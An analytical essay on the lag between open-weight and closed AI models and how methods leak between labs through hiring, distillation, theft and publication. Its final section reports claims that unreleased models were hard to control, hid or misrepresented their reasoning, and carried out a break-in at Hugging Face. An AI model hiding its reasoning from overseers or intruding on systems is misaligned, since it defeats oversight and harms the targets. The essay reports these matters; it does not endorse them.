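*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

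Neither figure measures the lag behind the best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. No open-weight model had reached 368, so nobody could yet calculate the lag. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so if the first open-weight model to match it comes out in May 2027, the lag will be six months.

Lags are also sensitive to small differences in scores, because the best closed score rises in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 300 in January and the next scores 340 in September. An open-weight model released in October has a lag of nine months if it scores 300, but only one month if it scores 301. This may partly explain why Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag of 175 days when it came out on 1 December, although it scored only 14 points less than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

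### Estimates from broad indexes

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score and averaged the results across scores. The gap sometimes closed completely, as when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

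In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The estimate does not establish that the gap had widened, because Epoch had changed its method and four months is well inside the interval for its earlier estimate.

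Both estimates favor the followers, since an open-weight model can count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. Epoch's estimate would have been six months instead of four if it had required a strictly higher score. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap in the 2026 estimate was eight ECI points, and Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so an eight-point rise takes about seven months.

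Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can.

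It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and argues that open-weight models caught up with the first leading model of each era about twice as fast as in the era before. They took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 to match o1-preview, and 4.8 to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper uses to mark the start of the era of AI agents. But three cases are very few, and the pattern depends on which model is chosen to start each era. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, another leading model from the start of the third era, which is much more than half the time they took to match o1-preview.

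The lag behind o1-preview also depends on the definition of catching up. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1 as the first equivalent, after 130 days. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell short, and only the version released in May 2025 caught up.

### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

Lags are longer on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. In the first half of 2026, analysts compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. From about 110 crossings, they estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. They also found that the lag had been growing since R1's release in January 2025.

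The most likely reason open-weight models lag further on private tests is that their developers train more heavily towards public ones, but some of the difference may come from the private tests themselves. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of one private test, FrontierMath, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Both problems would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

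The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an even larger difference for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek released the model in April 2026 with results matching those of closed models about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in five fields, including mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and judged it about eight months behind.

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimated both from the results, assuming that the chance of success is

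p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then converted ability into points, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out one day earlier, scored 1,260. This 460-point lead means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed 93% of the time.

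On familiar public tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 or better, scoring 90% to Opus's 91% on GPQA Diamond and 97% to 92% on one mathematics test. But it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages. Although CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

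CAISI (2026) later found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months in September 2026 on Epoch's own test, in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### Cyberattacks

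Governments follow the lag in hacking ability most closely, because it is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with the same skills as the leading ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the lag had fallen from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the attack results weaker evidence because it tested only a few networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the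 open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show how much the answer depends on the test:

| Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short hacking tasks, from AISI | 5 |
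| DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields, from CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks, from AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | overall ability, from CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated networks, from AISI | almost 7 |

Other estimates for hacking are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

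A follower can be close to the leaders on average but far behind in one important skill. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in a test of building web pages. Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days. A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in software from the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

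### When a follower knows the method but lacks chips

These lags measure how long a level of ability stays exclusive to closed models, which can be much longer or shorter than the time an idea stays secret. Take the imaginary companies Aster and Birch again. Suppose Aster publishes its method on the day it releases a model, and Birch has the method working in a small model a month later, but has only a tenth of Aster's compute. If Birch's compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut costs fourfold, its effective compute grows twentyfold. It makes up the factor of ten in

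12 × ln 10 / ln 20 = 9.2 months.

If export controls stopped Birch from adding compute, it would need 20 months. The replication lag is one month in both cases. Lags as long as those Epoch and CAISI measure could therefore arise even if the leaders had no secrets.

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and most of its training settings in May 2020, but not its code, data or parameters. Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but that the first open-weight equivalent, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. BLOOM, from an international research project, followed two months later.

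Cottier also estimated how much time the unpublished material would have saved. OpenAI's code would have saved Meta about two weeks. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, would have finished its smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B, about two months sooner with the code and about four weeks sooner with a suitable dataset. These estimates are uncertain, but all are small compared with 23 months.

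Most of the delay therefore had other causes, including the cost of compute and a shortage of experienced engineers. For some of that time, nobody was trying to produce an open copy, and Meta's training log covers only about 11 weeks. A capability lag includes any time before a follower decides to start, so it can greatly overstate how hard a method is to copy.

### When a follower matches the scores without the method

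Test scores can also understate how far a follower lags in learning the leader's method. If Aster keeps its method secret but Birch trains a model on the answers Aster's product gives to customers, Birch might match Aster's test scores in two months and still not know the method two years later. DeepSeek successfully distilled R1 into an Alibaba model without any further reinforcement learning, so a company that had only the examples R1 generated could have done the same.

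Training towards well-known tests has a similar effect. If a developer writes thousands of practice problems that resemble a public benchmark and trains its model on them, the model's score will rise faster than its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

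Improvements in shared methods alone probably can't explain one case in Epoch's data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, it would improve by a factor of 1.9 over 173 days, and even at tenfold a year it would improve only by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of roughly four to six unexplained.

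Moonshot may have had better methods of its own, used distillation, or trained its model towards the tests. Epoch also calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so part of the difference may not be real. Z.ai presents the same puzzle, since its fairly small model matched leading American ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests the simplest explanation is that the company is very good at its work.

Weak results on unfamiliar tests are a clue that a follower has matched the leaders' scores without learning their methods. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in exploiting software flaws. But a developer that knew every method but had few chips might show the same pattern, because it would have to concentrate on the skills that matter most to customers and for benchmark scores.

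A follower's next model would be better evidence. If Birch has only copied Aster's answers, it will struggle to improve until Aster releases something better to copy. If it has learned the method, it can keep improving on its own, as far as its computers allow.

### Release dates and closed rivals

Every estimate here also counts only released models. If a leader tests a model privately for 114 days and its follower waits only 14, the leader is 100 days further ahead than the gap between their release dates. Cloutier and colleagues use 114 days as a rough estimate of Anthropic's delay in releasing Fable 5. A leader's longer delay makes the measured lag too short, both as an estimate of the distance between the companies and of how long an idea has been secret.

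Comparing only open-weight models with closed ones overstates how far followers lag, because the first company to catch up with a leader is often another closed developer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored 153.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 23 days later, and Anthropic passed Google's score after 79 days. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini and scored 151.6.

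These scores have wide margins of error, but they suggest that companies with similar amounts of compute can be weeks apart while open-weight developers are months behind. Twenty-three days is very little time to work out a new method from a rival's product, train a large model with it and prepare it for release, so OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 Pro came out. If the two models share any unpublished methods, both companies probably had them before either model was public.

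## How ideas leave a laboratory

When two companies reach the same ability within weeks of each other, each may have found the method on its own, or one may have got it from the other. Methods and abilities can spread when employees change jobs, customers collect a model's answers, thieves copy files, or some developers publish their work. A departing engineer can take both the method and the skill to use it, while a customer who copies a model's answers gets some of its abilities but not the method.

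### People who change employers

The British company Zeki Data used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three direct competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two.

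Zeki's figures can also be used to estimate how many people leave other companies. If a company hires r people for each one who leaves and its staff grows by a fraction g a year, the fraction leaving each year is g / (r − 1). Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, and its technical staff has grown by 152% a year, so about 7% leave each year. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and its technical staff has grown by 97% a year, so about 21% leave. These estimates are crude because they combine hiring ratios for 2025 with average growth rates since 2022.

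Suppose 200 people know a secret method, 10% of them leave each year, and 60% of those who leave join one of three competitors. On average, one of them joins a competitor every month. If only 40 people know the method, this happens about every five months. The real flow of important secrets is probably slower, because fewer than one in five of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models or in models that also handle images and sound.

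A researcher who changes employers can bring the knowledge that a method works, the recipe, and the practical skill all at once. They also know which experiments failed. That knowledge is especially hard to police, because they can advise the new employer against an expensive test without revealing any document or explaining why.

Colleagues who move together can bring shared habits that a single recruit could not. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer and lead work on Gemini, went to OpenAI the same month.

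California does not enforce non-compete clauses, under a rule it adopted in 1872. Since 2024 it has also treated them as void regardless of where the employee signed them. Its courts have refused to let employers block a move on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. An engineer can therefore leave one laboratory and immediately join another, although taking files or disclosing trade secrets is still illegal.

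British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to paid non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year. A secret can become public before such a clause expires. Someone who left OpenAI on the day it previewed o1 and waited six months would have reached a competitor in March 2025, after DeepSeek had published its recipe. Practical skill loses value more slowly, so a waiting period delays its transfer without making it worthless.

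Companies in California can still sue over trade secrets, but an employee's move to a competitor is not enough to win. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to get the company's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that the judge did not let it do so again.

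The dismissal doesn't prove that no secrets leaked. The best evidence that a company is using a rival's method is in the company's training code, which the rival can't inspect. A court will order the company to hand over such evidence only after the plaintiff makes a plausible accusation, and xAI did not get that far. Making a plausible accusation would be even harder for a company that lost a method through an employee's memory than for one that can point to missing files.

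### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation can transfer abilities without anyone leaving a company. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A developer that distils its own model can see all of these probabilities, and trains the smaller model to minimise

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the larger model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the smaller model's. The total is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

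An ordinary customer usually sees only the words the larger model writes, not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives. If the model gives "so" a probability of 70%, "because" 25% and "but" 5%, the customer sees only the word it picks. A competitor therefore has to collect many answers, discard the bad ones, and train its own model to predict the text of the rest.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling the company's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table compares Anthropic's figures with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in the third stage of training R1.

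| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of R1's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 16 |

The comparison is rough, since one exchange may not produce one useful example. But it suggests that copied answers could have made up a large part of MiniMax's later training and a much smaller part of DeepSeek's. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and the figures support this more strongly for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

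Some of the alleged use went beyond copying answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Developers can also use a model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A company that does this already knows how reinforcement learning works and is using its rival's product to get the data and reliable grading the method needs. Teams that replicated R1 found these harder to obtain than the algorithm.

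Distillation can also be fast. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new model's results within a day of its release, without knowing how the leader trained it.

Just Security reports that OpenAI made similar allegations to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

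Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, in some cases to particular researchers, but has not published those records. It also used the allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees covered only R1 and OpenAI's models, not later models or Claude.

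Another reply is that everyone uses distillation. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" when companies apply it to their own models. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms of service and the use of Claude from China, where it does not sell access. Critics answered that AI companies had trained on other people's writing without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That may weaken its moral case, but it is irrelevant to how much its competitors learned.

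### Why hidden reasoning slows copying

OpenAI withheld o1's reasoning partly to make the model harder to imitate. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a competitor's model gets each step right 80% of the time. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the model solves the problem 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of the time. If the competitor can see o1's reasoning, it can train its model on every step. If that raised the accuracy of each step to 95%, the success rate would rise to 36%.

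If the follower sees only the final answer, its model has to find the steps by itself. The follower can still use the answer to check its model's attempts, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1-Zero. But at a success rate of 1.2%, the model needs about 87 attempts for each correct one. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the follower run a search that it could otherwise skip.

Followers can also try to reconstruct a model's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried something similar. The result may not match the model's original reasoning, but the Self-Taught Reasoner showed in 2022 that reasoning written to fit a known answer can be good enough to train on.

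One developer's secrecy is also less useful once another developer reveals its model's reasoning. After January 2025, anyone who wanted examples of long reasoning could get them from R1, with DeepSeek's permission. OpenAI's secrecy could protect only whatever made its own models' reasoning better than R1's.

The main defence is to recognise and block suspicious customers. This is difficult because the accounts don't stand out by volume. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Resellers also mix distillation with ordinary requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it now looks for coordinated patterns across accounts, checks some customers' identities more strictly, shares warning signs with other companies, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

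### Theft

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of information about its computing systems, not a training method. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres used to train large models. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that planned to train such models.

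According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Google discovered those uploads only after Ding tried to take more files in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

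The court sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations linked to the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

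Ding was disorganised, yet he took 2,000 pages from one of the world's richest technology companies and went unnoticed for more than a year. A skilled spy might take more or stay hidden for longer. But the case is weak evidence about how useful stolen documents are, because nobody has publicly shown that a competitor built a comparable system from the ones Ding took.

A secret can also leak through conversation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Officials describe the device as part of an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

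The engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and OpenAI found no proof that the engineer took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). In November a judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia, the engineer's home country (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

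Whatever the trial establishes, some secrets are short enough for a hidden microphone to capture easily. Dean counts a laboratory's secrets as insecure if it loses one kilobyte a month, which a person could read aloud in about 80 seconds. Reading Ding's 2,000 pages aloud, at 500 words a page, would take more than four and a half days without a break.

### Papers and open releases

Some developers disclose their methods themselves. An open-weight release reveals a model's architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing how its parts fit together, but it doesn't reveal the training data or the order of the training stages. A good technical report can describe the training recipe on the day it comes out, as DeepSeek's paper on R1 did, though competitors may need months to get the recipe to work.

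American developers have used Chinese reports. Ai2 first trained Tülu 3 with PPO, then switched to DeepSeek's GRPO in February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that Meta hoped to use some of DeepSeek's advances in its systems.

The most valuable information in these reports may be that a method works at scale. Late in 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, after testing it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot AI reported that a modified version needed about half as much training compute as AdamW, the standard procedure. In July it described training Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, with a further modified version. An American company that had doubted whether Muon would work in a large model could learn from Moonshot's reports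 that it did, without paying for its own test.

Nobody outside the American companies knows how much they rely on such reports. Amodei wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that its V3 model contained real innovations, but predicted that American companies would match its low costs through their own normal progress rather than by copying it. He may be right, but a company that publishes little can use a competitor's idea without anyone finding out. OpenAI and Anthropic can learn much more from DeepSeek's reports than DeepSeek can from theirs.

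China may reduce that flow. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

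Because of the exemption, the draft doesn't restrict GRPO or the design of R1, which are already public. The draft's effect on new methods depends on how officials apply it. If a licence for an open release is quick and routine, Chinese developers could keep publishing much as they do now. If officials refuse licences for the most valuable methods, foreign competitors would lose the reports they most want to read. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance while the final list is pending, so even a mild version would add some delay.

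### Compartments inside the companies

The leading laboratories protect their methods mainly by limiting who knows them. Amodei said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2023 that Anthropic told people about an efficiency gain only if they needed to know, so that very few could leak all of its gains, although more could leak one.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a similar system, known as "tenting". While o1 was in development under the name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, controlled access to certain rooms by fingerprint, and blocked unapproved internet connections.

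Dean's assumption about spies gives an idea of how much compartments can help. Suppose a company has ten secret methods and 1,000 technical staff, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy. If all the staff know all ten methods, there is a 99% chance that at least one spy knows them. If the company instead gives each method to a separate group of 40, each method has an 18% chance of being known to a spy. The company should then expect to lose about two of the ten. Compartments therefore greatly reduce the expected loss, but the company still has an 87% chance of losing at least one method.

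Other measures protect a finished model but do little to protect an idea. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that stored its models' parameters. At a limit of one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes of parameters, which gives the company time to notice. A one-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take a thousandth of a second to copy, and an employee could simply remember it.

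Compartments also slow research. If ten groups each know one method, nobody can see which of the 45 possible pairs work badly together. This matters for language models, because the gains from separate improvements often don't multiply. Someone has to know all the methods to choose the best combination, and that person becomes the most valuable target for a spy or a recruiter.

People may also work less well when they don't know what their work is for. In a talk about wartime Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the army had recruited young technicians to run calculating machines for the atomic bomb project without telling them the purpose. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain, they finished nine in three months and invented improvements of their own. This is one man's recollection of an extreme case, and the technicians may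 also have improved with practice. But AI companies rely on their engineers to notice unexpected results, which is hard if the engineers don't know what the results should look like.

Secrecy may also cause departures. DeepMind's recruitment weakened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Nolan reports that Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules may have put off people who wanted to do open research. Rivals' pay and shares could also explain the change, so the timing is weak evidence. If Zeki's researchers are right, though, rules meant to keep methods inside DeepMind may have encouraged some people who knew those methods to take jobs elsewhere.

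### Short secrets and long ones

People are probably the most important route for a method that fits in a few lines. An employee can remember it, explain it in an hour and leave no evidence. California law makes it easy for employees to move to a competitor, which can openly hire them but could not legally pay them for a document. Distillation rarely reveals such a method. A foreign government may do better with a spy or a microphone, which can let it learn the secret without alerting the company or waiting for anyone to resign.

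A method that rests on years of engineering is harder to take than a short secret, which any one recruit could bring in full. If the method has eight parts, each understood by five different people, a competitor that hires three of those 40 people at random will learn about 2.7 parts on average. To learn the whole method, it would need to hire much of the team, as Anthropic has begun to do with AlphaFold's. Stolen documents would help a company that already had skilled engineers, and published reports can fill some of the gaps.

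Distillation may be better than either for someone who wants only the resulting abilities. Even if a model took years to engineer, a competitor can start collecting its answers to train on as soon as it is on sale. A leading developer with a complicated method therefore has more to fear from its customers than from one disloyal engineer, unless it keeps the model for its own use.

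## What outsiders can still see

A competitor that hires an engineer, collects a model's answers or steals a file has no reason to tell anyone else what it learned. The public depends mainly on what developers choose to publish, what the law makes them disclose and what their staff reveal. Developers publish less about their methods than they did in 2017, when Google described the Transformer.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

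In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

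As with DeepMind's six-month non-competes, a competitor may reveal a method before the delay ends, especially if the company already sells a product based on it.

Such delays were not entirely new. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months. Outsiders can measure a delay once the paper appears, but a review that stops a paper leaves no public trace. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. That may go too far, since Fortune describes the embargo as covering only some sensitive papers on generative AI, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that companies more broadly were keeping research private that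 they might once have shared.

### Measuring openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of developers' openness, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37.

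Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary, explains that the indicators changed for the first time in 2025 and that several became harder to satisfy. The index also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the drop. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the compute used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

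The index is a poor guide to whether companies hide their algorithms. Of its 34 indicators on how developers build their models, 29 concern data or computing. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it had published its method for training R1 that January. The most relevant result is that Google, OpenAI and four other companies scored zero for basic information about their models, including size and architecture.

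Training code has become scarcer too. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Companies now make nearly all notable models, so the figure mostly reflects commercial decisions. But a developer can disclose its method without its code, as DeepSeek did when it explained how it trained R1 but didn't release the full training code. A company could also release code that leaves out its best ideas.

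### What developers still publish

Chinese developers remain the most important source of published training methods. Their publications include the reports on R1 and Kimi K2. In September 2025, DeepSeek also published the design of a new form of attention, together with the parameters of an experimental model that uses it, V3.2-Exp. In an ordinary Transformer, each new token draws on every earlier one. DeepSeek added a small network that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that step handles about 62 times fewer tokens, although the small network still has to scan them all.

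Google has also continued to publish new architectures. In November 2025 its researchers introduced Nested Learning, in which different parts of a model learn at different speeds so that the model can take in new information without losing old skills. Outsiders can't tell whether Google uses the idea in Gemini. A company is more willing to publish a method it doesn't need, so its papers may give a misleading picture of the methods its products use.

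The leading laboratories are much more open about what their models discover. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, counted 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He also described a coincidence in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that calculating the permanent of a table of numbers is fundamentally harder than calculating the determinant, a similar quantity. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

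Such results are good evidence of what a company's private models can do, because anyone can check a proof without access to the models. But they are almost no evidence of how the company trained the models.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many of the strongest models have no customers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training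 new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how large the gap is, but there is public evidence that it exists. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce the October proofs. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce the proofs, but the break-in was much harder to keep private because it involved another company.

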